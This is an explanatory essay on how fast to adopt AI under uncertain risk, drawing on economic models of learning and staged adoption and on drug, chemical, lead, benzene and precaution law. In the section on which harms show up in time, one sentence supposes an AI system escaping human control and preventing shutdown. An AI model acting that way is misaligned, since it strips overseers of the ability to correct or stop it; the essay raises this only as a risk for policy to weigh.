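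Because beliefs about the risk improve with time, the best policy is to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and add the others gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. Their formula implies that the faster-improving technology should enter its first sectors sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but take longer to reach the most dangerous ones.

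A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage after a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay loses little if most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The delays of 40 and 60 years depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts for AI. The new technology is assumed to be no better than the old one at the start, so delaying early on gives up almost nothing. The example also discounts the future at 4% a year. If damage grows at 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times the first year's damage, compared with about 71 times at 2.6%. Much of the extra delay arises because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate.

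In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage, which is a clear reason for regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Both measures require some knowledge of where the damage would be greatest.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn.

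### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a society that chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods, from none (0) to full adoption (1). Full adoption produces a benefit *b* in each period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and full adoption also does damage *d*. The chance of discovering the harm after the first period equals the amount of AI adopted in that period. If society adopts 30% of the possible amount, it has a 30% chance of discovering a harm that exists, and if it adopts none, it has no chance of discovering it.

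Let *b* be 1, *d* be 4, and the discount factor δ (the present value of a benefit of 1 in the second period) be 0.9. These are the same proportions as in the example of the company's weights. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below *b* / *d*, or 25%.

Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Full adoption in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, so society continues only if it is harmless. The expected payoff is

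*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

At a 20% chance of harm, this is 0.2 + 0.72, or 0.92. At 30%, it is −0.2 + 0.63, or 0.43. Society expects to lose by adopting in the first period, but what it learns is worth more than the loss. Adoption pays as long as

μ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*) = 1.9 / 4.9,

which is about 38.8%. The conference draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 61%, and its formula for irreversible adoption also contains an error. The figures here come directly from the payoffs that the draft defines.

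If adoption is irreversible, a society that discovers harm is stuck with whatever it has already adopted. When the chance of harm is low enough for adoption to be worthwhile, the best amount in the first period is

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − μ*d*) / [2δμ(*d* − *b*)],

up to a maximum of 1. At a 20% chance of harm, this gives 0.685, or about 69%. Society holds back almost a third of the possible adoption so that it has less to regret if it discovers harm. At 30%, the best positive amount has an expected payoff of −0.065, so society should adopt nothing.

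Society should still adopt about 41% when the chance of harm is just below 28.6%, even though AI will do more harm than good on average in the first period, but it should adopt none when the chance is just above 28.6%. Two regulators whose estimates of that chance differ by one percentage point could therefore reasonably recommend very different policies.

The table adds a case in which laboratory research settles the question by the second period without any adoption. The research in this case is more reliable than the laboratory learning in Gans's paper, and the case shows most clearly how the answer depends on the source of evidence.

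| How society learns about harm | Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | If irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Only from use | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Only from use | 30% | 100% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 30% and adoption is reversible, society should wait if laboratory work will show whether the harm is real, and adopt fully if only use will show it. The published version of Gans's paper (2025) keeps the general conclusion that learning from use favours faster adoption, and more strongly when adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's short summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, makes the practical point that a case for a pause has to rest on what can be learned during it.

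Gans's conclusion also depends on the assumptions that harm appears soon enough for society to respond and that the damage is only four times the benefit. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, the threshold for reversible adoption would fall from 38.8% to 1.9%. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and the argument for speed does not apply to a catastrophe from which society could not recover.

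### Which harms show up in time

Laboratory tests work best for measuring what a model can do. AISI could learn that a model can break into a hardened network without running it against a real one, and a trial can measure how much a model helps novices with biology before it is released. Gans observes that laboratory results are most useful when the process being studied works the same way outside the laboratory, as with many physical products. They are less useful when people change their behaviour in response to AI.

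Gans includes education among his examples. AI may make students harder to assess and discourage them from working, but over several years it may also give them personal tuition they could not otherwise get. A short trial in one classroom would miss how schools, employers and universities adapted. The same is true of job losses. A company that trials an AI assistant can see which tasks it takes over, but not what happens to wages when every competitor uses one. Very rare failures may also appear only in use, because no laboratory can run enough tests to find them.

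For these harms, delaying AI may delay the evidence as well as the damage. But if the evidence comes only from widespread use, AI may already be difficult to abandon by the time it arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using AI even after it was clearly harming students' learning. A regulator who wanted to learn from schools would do better to let some adopt AI while others kept their old methods, which would provide a comparison and keep those methods available to return to.

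For some harms, waiting for decisive evidence from real-world use is unsafe. If attackers used a model's published weights to start a pandemic, the proof that the weights were dangerous would come too late to withhold them. Proof would also come too late if an AI system escaped human control and could prevent people from shutting it down. For dangers like these, decision-makers have to rely on laboratory tests, smaller incidents and reasoning about what could happen, even if that evidence stays inconclusive.

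A single model can pose several of these dangers. The company might learn about hacking from a test next week, about dependence on its chatbot from a year of use, and about a biological attack only after it had happened. The company therefore has reason to release the model on its own servers and keep the weights private, so that it can learn from customers and still be able to withdraw the model.

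### Small trials

A limited trial can combine some of the advantages of laboratory testing and real use. In the commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments rather than a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit them.

A trial's usefulness depends on how much a small number of users can reveal. In Gans's formal model, a trial with 5% adoption has only a 5% chance of exposing a harm. If the chance of harm was 30% before the trial, finding nothing would lower it only to 28.9%, which is still too high to justify wider adoption, so the trial would be useless. But if 5% adoption were certain to expose the harm, the trial would have an expected payoff of 0.62 when adoption is reversible, compared with 0.43 for full adoption. Even if the 5% adoption were irreversible, the payoff would be 0.58, compared with zero for adopting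 nothing.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume something closer to the second case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the first few users provide a disproportionate share of the information, and once there are enough of them, the developer is sure to learn something. Some uncertainty remains even then, because short-run effects can differ from long-run ones. When the uncertainty is high and the developer can still withdraw the product, a limited release is often the best way to begin.

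In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues see it as a way to learn about risks before offering the model more widely. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who believes that AI's risks are real but that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". A limited release is one way to do that, so Altman's view leaves open how many people should have access at first.

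A restricted release can miss some harms. Approved users are unlikely to behave like attackers, so an uneventful trial is weak evidence about misuse by criminals. The trial may also be too small to reveal rare failures or effects on a whole economy. It is most informative about common problems that affect users directly, such as bad advice or software that damages their files. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, so they would have a regulator decide whether to require a trial and whether to allow a wider release afterwards.

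### Paying for the ability to act later

Governments can keep their options open by preparing to regulate before they know which rules they need. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that preparing takes so long that a government that waits for clear evidence may be unable to respond in time. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for employees who disclose dangers, information sharing between allied governments, and the capacity to test models before release. They would also let regulators update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

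Authority held in reserve has option value only if officials can use it when the evidence arrives. They may need staff who understand the models, access to developers' information and a legal power that covers the danger. Rinehart argues that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them, but detection helps only if someone can then act.

A simple example shows how to estimate the value of preparation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model on a company's servers is doing $40 million of damage a year, and that without preparation a government would take a year to stop it. If the model were harmful, cutting the response to two months would prevent ten months of damage, or about $33 million. The expected saving is about $6.7 million, so preparation is worth buying if it costs less than that. Preparation would save nothing if the company had published the weights and the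 government had no way to limit the damage.

Winter and Bullock expect their measures to place negligible burdens on AI companies. That seems plausible for hiring government experts or protecting whistleblowers, but mandatory testing could delay releases. Flexible powers would also leave companies less sure of the rules they will face, a drawback Rinehart acknowledges. A government with more power to act can also make mistakes more quickly. Expert staff and access to information are the easiest parts to defend, since they would help officials reject bad rules as well as adopt good ones.

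Society can also invest in reducing the damage, which Gans compares to buying insurance. Stronger computer security, support for people who lose their jobs and better tools against misinformation could be useful whether or not a particular model proves harmful. Some protection has to come early. A library could time-stamp historical records now so that nobody could later pass off AI-generated forgeries as older documents, but it could not do this after the forgeries had spread.

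Investments like these can change the adoption decision more than another year of waiting would. In Gans's model, if adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 30%, there should be no adoption when the damage is 4. If preparation halved the damage to 2, adoption should be full from the start, with an expected payoff of 0.76. Learning would matter less because a mistake would do less damage.

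Gans also recommends funding several ways of building AI, even if one dominates the market. Nuclear power is a cautionary example because military needs shaped the choice of reactor designs, and the industry then found it hard to switch to ones that might have been safer or more efficient. If today's leading AI designs turned out to have a serious flaw, already having a workable alternative would make it easier for a regulator to tell companies to stop using them.

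## Who had to prove what in drug, chemical and environmental law

Long before anyone built an AI model, lawmakers put the burden of proof on a product's maker in some laws and on the regulator in others, occasionally for the same substance. Many of these decisions are old enough to compare with what scientists learned later.

### Drugs and dietary supplements

In 1937 an American company dissolved an early antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent it had not tested, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring the maker of a new drug to send the FDA evidence that it was safe. The maker could still sell the drug without the agency's approval if the agency did not object within 60 days.

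In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for more evidence, at first because she thought the applicant's safety data were thin and later also because of reports of nerve damage. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects. By the time the German maker withdrew it in November 1961, it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, it would have gone on sale, because she only had evidence of nerve damage, a milder harm than the birth defects.

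Since Congress strengthened the law in 1962, a new drug can be used only in trials until the FDA approves it, and its maker must provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA also applied this standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984, it had judged 1,051 of the 3,443 products reviewed (about 31%) ineffective.

Dietary supplements follow nearly the opposite rule. Under a 1994 law, the government must prove that a supplement poses a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury, and the product can stay on sale until then. A company that uses an ingredient first sold after 1994 must notify the FDA 75 days before marketing the product and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe, but it doesn't need approval.

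The main test of this law was ephedra, a plant extract that companies sold for weight loss. Companies that sold its active ingredient, ephedrine, as an asthma medicine had to follow the rules for drugs. The FDA proposed limits on the supplements in 1997 but withdrew most of them in 2000, after congressional auditors criticized its reliance on reports of individual injuries. A government-funded review of the trials, which Paul Shekelle and colleagues published in 2003, found that users lost about 0.9 kilograms a month more than people taking a placebo. Their odds of heart palpitations and of psychiatric or digestive symptoms were two to four times as high. Even together, the trials were too small to detect a serious harm that affected fewer than about one user in 1,000.

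The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, relying on the drug's known effects on the heart as well as the trials and injury reports. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2006, accepting that the agency could weigh the risk against the very small benefit. The government had therefore met its burden without conclusive proof, but doing so took seven years. For much of that time Metabolife, a leading seller, had thousands of health complaints from customers that it had not given to the FDA. Companies had no duty to report serious injuries until Congress created one in 2006.

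### Industrial chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to submit a new chemical to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for review before selling it. But tens of thousands of chemicals already in use could stay on the market without any safety testing (Rothschild, 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). To restrict one of these, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", taking the economic consequences into account. The agency often couldn't order a company to test a chemical unless it already had evidence of a possible risk, which was hard to get without tests.

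The EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Scientists had broadly agreed by the 1960s that it caused cancer, so the dispute was mainly about the remedy. The agency began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and banned almost all uses in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The act required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the judges held that the EPA therefore needed a stronger justification for a ban than for a restriction. The EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation under the act. It had not worked out what labels or controls on use would cost, or how many lives they would save. Nor had it assessed the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer.

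Much of this criticism was reasonable. The EPA had left out options like the cheap filter in the hypothetical AI company's case, which could be better than a restriction even when the restriction was better than nothing. The agency estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But the cost per life varied widely between products, and banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each.

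The calculation also stopped at the year 2000, although asbestos can take decades to cause cancer. The EPA called any later lives saved "unquantified benefits", and the judges would not let it treat them as a justification for almost any cost. Rothschild argues from the agency's archives that the EPA could have justified the ban by using information it had to quantify those benefits. On this account, the EPA's failure to compare costs and benefits fully did more damage than the requirement to compare them.

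The EPA did not reissue the ban, and for decades it did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the act. Rothschild cites an estimate that asbestos now kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. Most of those deaths result from exposure long before 1991, so the estimate doesn't measure the harm from the ruling, but it does show how much harm a slow-acting product can do before a regulator decides whether to restrict it.

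Congress reformed the act in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" test. The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. It can order tests more easily and must reach a finding on a new chemical before anyone sells it, but it must still justify restrictions on existing chemicals. The agency then returned to asbestos, starting with chrysotile, the only type still used commercially in the country. It completed its evaluation in December 2020 and banned the remaining uses in 2024, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell recounts.

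The Fifth Circuit left that ban in place without approving the evidence for it. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on November 19, the court dismissed every challenge because no challenger had established a right to sue. The lawyer Jon Gelman notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026) that this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal.

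Two months earlier, the same appeals court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. The rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the others under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court also set aside the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule depended (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). Ten years after the reform, it is still unclear how much evidence the EPA needs. The agency has also been reconsidering what its evaluations must cover. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes a proposal to let it leave out particular uses and exposures instead of assessing the whole chemical.

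The European Union adopted a different system, called REACH, in 2006. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company must register a chemical with safety information before making or importing more than a tonne of it a year. Larger quantities require more data. The rule also covered chemicals already in use, although companies had until 2018 to register the smallest quantities.

REACH shifts less of the burden of proof to companies than its slogan, "no data, no market", implies. A company must supply data before it can sell a chemical, but registration does not mean that regulators have found the chemical safe. To restrict most chemicals, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk. Companies must prove more for listed substances of very high concern. To keep using one, a company must show either that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and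 no suitable alternative exists.

Companies also do not always supply what the law requires. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the registrations they checked for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. Those chemicals could generally stay on sale while officials pursued the missing data.

### Leaded petrol and benzene

Two American court rulings are often presented as opposites. A 1976 ruling let the EPA restrict leaded petrol without proof that it had harmed anyone. A 1980 ruling stopped the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from tightening the workplace limit on benzene, although everyone agreed that benzene could cause leukaemia.

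Oil companies had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines run better. By the early 1970s, scientists knew that lead was poisonous in large amounts and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but not how much harm that airborne lead did. This was hard to measure because people also took in lead from food, old paint and dust, nobody was entirely free of lead, and researchers could not ethically poison volunteers.

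The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive that "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency found that lead in gasoline posed a "significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut it over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Manufacturers argued that the law required proof of actual harm, or at least proof that harm was probable.

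The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that danger depends on both the severity and the probability of a harm, so a small chance of a grave harm could justify action as much as a large chance of a lesser one. The action threshold gives the same result. The majority would not allow "hunches or wild guesses", but it accepted a conclusion drawn from many suggestive but inconclusive studies.

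This is sound statistics if the studies are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that airborne lead is harmful, and each of five studies is twice as likely to give its result if lead is harmful as if it is not. One study would raise the probability to 33%, and all five would raise it to 89%. Studies that share a flaw add much less. None of the EPA's large population studies had measured how much lead people ate, so they could all have been wrong for the same reason. Two small laboratory experiments that did account for diet were therefore especially useful, and they agreed with the agency's calculations.

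The ruling depended heavily on the judges' deference to the regulator. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the EPA's decision had a rational basis in the evidence. It acknowledged that it might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, so an EPA unwilling to act could probably have used the same record to justify doing nothing.

Later evidence strongly supported the restriction. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The EPA's rule was only partly responsible for that decline, because new cars that needed unleaded petrol also contributed. The agency had treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning sign. US health officials now use 3.5 micrograms per 100 millilitres, less than a tenth of the earlier level, to identify children with unusually high exposure.

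The benzene case concerned a workplace exposure limit set by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Studies had linked leukaemia to high exposure, but there was little direct evidence about workers at the existing limit of 10 parts per million (ppm). OSHA presumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so in 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm, the lowest level it considered feasible. It estimated that this would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

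The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. The justices were divided on their reasons, but the leading opinion held that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. It also held that by presuming danger, the agency had shifted the burden of proof to industry without permission from Congress. The opinion defined "significant" only roughly. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer clearly would not count, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

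The leading opinion let OSHA rely on the best available evidence rather than scientific certainty. It suggested that the agency monitor the health of workers exposed below its limit, so that it could tighten the limit if it proved too high. The case differed from the lead case partly in the statute and partly in what the agency had done. The EPA had assessed how large the risk was likely to be, while OSHA had adopted a policy that made the size of the risk almost irrelevant.

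Taken literally, however, the benzene test can still reject a precaution worth taking. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a chemical kills one worker in 100 and a 60% chance that it is harmless. The risk is probably not significant, so the precaution fails the test. Yet the average risk is one in 250, four times the one in 1,000 that might justify action. An agency could avoid this result by assessing the average risk, but a more-likely-than-not standard encourages it to ignore the worse possibility.

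The limit stayed at 10 ppm until 1987, when OSHA made the finding the ruling required and again cut the limit to 1 ppm, according to OSHA's *90 FR 28321 Benzene*. By then the evidence was stronger. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) found that workers exposed to benzene had died of leukaemia about 3.4 times as often as expected, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6.4.

*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that exposure above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. Industry witnesses had told OSHA that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which comes to at most three over the whole delay. Even the lower estimate is ten times the industry figure. The range is very wide, though, and the justices were not responsible for the entire delay, because they had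 left OSHA free to try again and the agency took seven years to do so.

### Precaution in European and trade law

European law gives regulators more explicit permission to act under uncertainty, through the precautionary principle. The EU's founding treaties name the principle as a basis of environmental policy, and the EU's courts have extended it to health. Its position in international law is less firm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it is a general principle of international law and would oblige states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, but they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content.

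The EU courts set out the limits of the precautionary principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had long given livestock small doses of antibiotics to make the animals grow faster. Pfizer made one of these, virginiamycin, which is closely related to antibiotics that doctors use against dangerous infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. A Danish experiment on rats had shown this kind of transfer, but nobody had shown that farm use had made a human infection untreatable. The EU's own scientific committee concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. EU governments withdrew its authorization anyway in December 1998.

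Pfizer sued and lost. The court held that officials did not have to wait until research had fully demonstrated the risk or until people fell ill, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. They needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and the available data had to adequately support their claim of a danger. They could depart from their scientific committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

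This standard is lower than the one in the benzene case, because officials need not show that a significant risk is more likely than not, but they still bear the initial burden. Under the Pfizer ruling, the precautionary principle therefore does not by itself make companies prove their products safe, although it is often described that way. Legislators can impose that requirement, as they have for drugs.

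The later evidence on virginiamycin is mixed. Denmark stopped using it in January 1998, and resistance in one species of gut bacteria in Danish chickens fell from 66% of samples in 1997 to 34% in 2000. Farm use had clearly been promoting resistance. The benefit to human patients has been much harder to measure. Critics of the European bans, including Mark Casewell and colleagues in 2003, pointed out that after the bans animals suffered more infections and farmers used more antibiotics to treat them.

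World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are stricter because countries can use health scares to keep out foreign food. A government that restricts imports for health reasons must normally base the restriction on a risk assessment. But Article 5.7 of the agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a government restrict a product provisionally, using the information it has, when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then seek the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

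The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones tested these rules. The ban applied to American and Canadian imports from 1989, and both countries challenged it. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the EU because its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. The judges accepted that a government could rely on a respectable minority of scientists. They also said that Article 5.7 reflected the precautionary principle, but the EU had not relied on that article. The principle could not excuse the EU from assessing the risk.

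The EU kept its ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorized the United States to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European exports a year. After commissioning more research, the EU permanently banned one hormone in 2003 and provisionally banned five others. A second round of litigation ended in 2008 without settling whether the new bans were lawful, and the two sides then agreed on a larger quota for hormone-free beef. An international committee of food scientists considers the residues safe at approved doses, while European advisers still see a possible risk. The provisional bans have lasted more than 20 years. A duty to seek evidence does little to resolve a dispute if neither the research nor the review has a deadline.

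### Counting the mistakes on each side

A few vivid cases cannot show whether regulators generally act too early or too late. For the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 cases that opponents of precaution had cited as false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms, meaning that a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had regulated the product.

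Two of the four false alarms differed greatly in the harm they did. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. A year later the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, so saccharin stayed on sale. Scientists later found that the cancer depended on features of rats that people do not share, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

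Hansen and Tickner's review shows that critics often call something a false alarm on weak grounds. Its count of four false alarms in 88 cases does not show that only about 5% of all precautions are mistaken, because the cases came from critics' lists rather than a complete record of past precautions, and some of the unsettled cases may yet prove to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also put cases in which a precaution created a different danger into a separate category. That is sensible, but it leaves out much of the harm that Sunstein fears from precaution. The agency's wider report cannot supply the overall rate either, because it concentrated on hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol, where governments acted too late.

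The economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 drug law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated what patients would have gained from the missing drugs and subtracted what they saved by not buying useless ones. By his estimate, the law on balance cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

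Peltzman's central assumption was that the law had caused the whole decline. But the number of new drugs had already begun to fall after 1959, and the thalidomide disaster made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas dealt with part of the first problem by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If nothing else separated the two countries, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the raw decline suggests.

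The pharmacologist William Wardell called the result a "drug lag", because British patients often received new drugs years before Americans did. One of his main examples was practolol, a heart drug he estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to cause serious damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. This doesn't refute Wardell's argument, because related drugs did prevent deaths after heart attacks, and Americans waited years for them too. But people who estimate the lives lost to delay usually assume that the delayed product is as good as it first appears, which is what the delay is meant to check.

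From 1992, drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at 56,000 years at most, even if the extra speed was responsible for every later safety withdrawal. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. These findings are compatible because more staff can shorten a review without weakening it, while officials facing a fixed deadline can feel pushed to approve a drug before they have finished checking it.

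Doctors can often identify the people injured by a dangerous drug that a regulator approved, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if a good drug had been approved sooner. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. For chemicals the problem is often reversed, because a cancer that appears 30 years after exposure has no obvious cause, while a factory closure caused by a ban is easy to see.

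### When makers have to prove safety

These rules divide the burden in several ways:

| Rule | Who must provide the evidence | What the evidence must show | While the matter is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs since 1962 | Maker | The drug is safe and works | Off the market, except in trials |
| US supplements since 1994 | FDA | Significant or unreasonable risk | On sale |
| US existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | EPA | Unreasonable risk that no milder measure would control | On sale |
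| EU chemicals under REACH | Maker, to register | Required safety data | Off the market until registered |
| EU chemicals under REACH | Authorities, to restrict | Unacceptable risk | On sale |
| US leaded petrol, 1976 | EPA | Significant risk, with a rational basis in the evidence | On sale until the EPA acts |
| US workplace limits since 1980 | OSHA | Significant risk is more likely than not | Old limit stays |
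| EU feed antibiotics, 2002 | EU institutions | Risk with adequate scientific support | Officials may withdraw the product |

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker is that the maker usually has the information or can get it most cheaply. A drug company knows what is in its product and can run a trial. Metabolife knew about its customers' complaints years before the FDA did. If the regulator has the burden, a company can protect its sales by not looking for problems or keeping quiet about them.

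That argument is weaker when many products cause harm together. No single refiner could have shown how much its petrol added to a child's blood lead, and Pfizer could not have tracked resistant bacteria through every farm and hospital in Europe. Public agencies were better placed to do that research. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the decision-maker. A law can assign these duties to different parties, as REACH does for most chemicals, so a company can be responsible for reporting what it knows even if the regulator must make the final case.

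Whether harm can be undone should matter just as much. Lead from exhaust stays in the soil and asbestos fibres stay in the lungs, so a regulator who waits for proof cannot repair the damage. American law nevertheless gave the EPA a heavy burden of proof for asbestos, while requiring drug companies to prove the value of medicines that patients could stop taking. The reasons are more historical than logical. Congress tightened drug law after public disasters, but let existing chemicals stay on the market because factories, jobs and other products depended on them. It is much easier to impose a burden of proof before a product spreads, when it has few users to defend it.

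Delay does the most harm when a product has large benefits and no good substitute. A patient with a fatal disease may die while waiting for a drug trial, which is why the best standard of proof in Isakov and colleagues' calculations was so much looser for pancreatic cancer. A dieter who had to wait for ephedra would have missed out on losing about an extra kilogram a month. By this measure, American law was too lenient toward ephedra and may be too strict toward some drugs for fatal diseases.

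The burden of proof also determines who gains from delay. The EPA took ten years to ban asbestos, the FDA took seven to ban ephedra, and OSHA took nine to restore its benzene limit. Companies could keep selling or using the product during that time, so they had little reason to help settle the question. A drug company earns nothing from a new drug until it has the evidence, so it has a strong reason to finish the trial. But it will pay for a trial only if it expects to recover the money. Putting the burden on the maker may therefore keep a product from people who need it because nobody will pay for the tests. This could happen with an old drug that might treat a new disease but that any company can copy, or with a useful chemical that sells only a few tonnes a year.

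## Permission tied to further evidence

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by making a *provisional decision*, tied to further evidence and a review date. Health services have long experience of this because they often have to decide whether to pay for a treatment soon after it goes on sale, when there is the least evidence.

### Seven questions and four outcomes

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, set out a procedure for bodies such as England's NICE. It has four possible outcomes:

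- *Approve* the treatment for general use.
- *Approve with research*, so that patients can have the treatment while a study continues.
- Allow it *only in research*, so that patients can have it only by joining a study.
- *Reject* it.

The starting point is the treatment's *net health effect*. This is the health that its patients gain, minus the health that other patients lose because the money is no longer available for their care. The assessor works through seven questions:

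1. On current evidence, is the net health effect above zero?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that nobody could recover later?
3. Does more research look worthwhile?
4. Could that research go ahead after approval? (For a treatment that fails question 1, could it go ahead without approval?)
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as the treatment's future price?
6. Would the research be worth more than it costs?
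7. Would approving now do more good than it gives up?

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. If approval would commit no significant unrecoverable costs, and any research available is worth its price, the outcomes are as follows:

| Net health effect on current evidence | The research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Not needed | Approve |
| Positive | Possible after approval | Approve with research |
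| Positive | Impossible after approval | Only in research, unless early access is worth more than the evidence |
| Negative | Not needed | Reject |
| Negative | Possible without approval | Only in research |
| Negative | Possible only through general use | Approve with research, if the evidence is worth more than the interim loss; otherwise reject |

The third row means that an assessor may hold back a treatment that looks worthwhile. Once NICE approves a treatment, its maker has little reason to pay for another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to choose at random which patients go without it. If approving a treatment now would add 300 years of healthy life over the next three years, but would prevent a three-year trial whose results would add 500 for later patients, the assessor should allow the treatment only in research.

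Unrecoverable costs can lead to the same outcome even when the study could continue after approval. If a hospital buys a machine that should last ten years and NICE reverses its approval after three, the hospital cannot recover the money it expected to spread over patients in the other seven. Some treatments also do harm or cost a lot at first, and their benefits make up for this slowly. A patient with a chronic disease can often wait for better evidence before starting such a treatment, but a patient with an acute illness cannot. If the missing information will arrive without a study, for instance because a cheaper rival is about to go on sale, the option value of waiting may make it best for the assessor to reject a worthwhile treatment for now.

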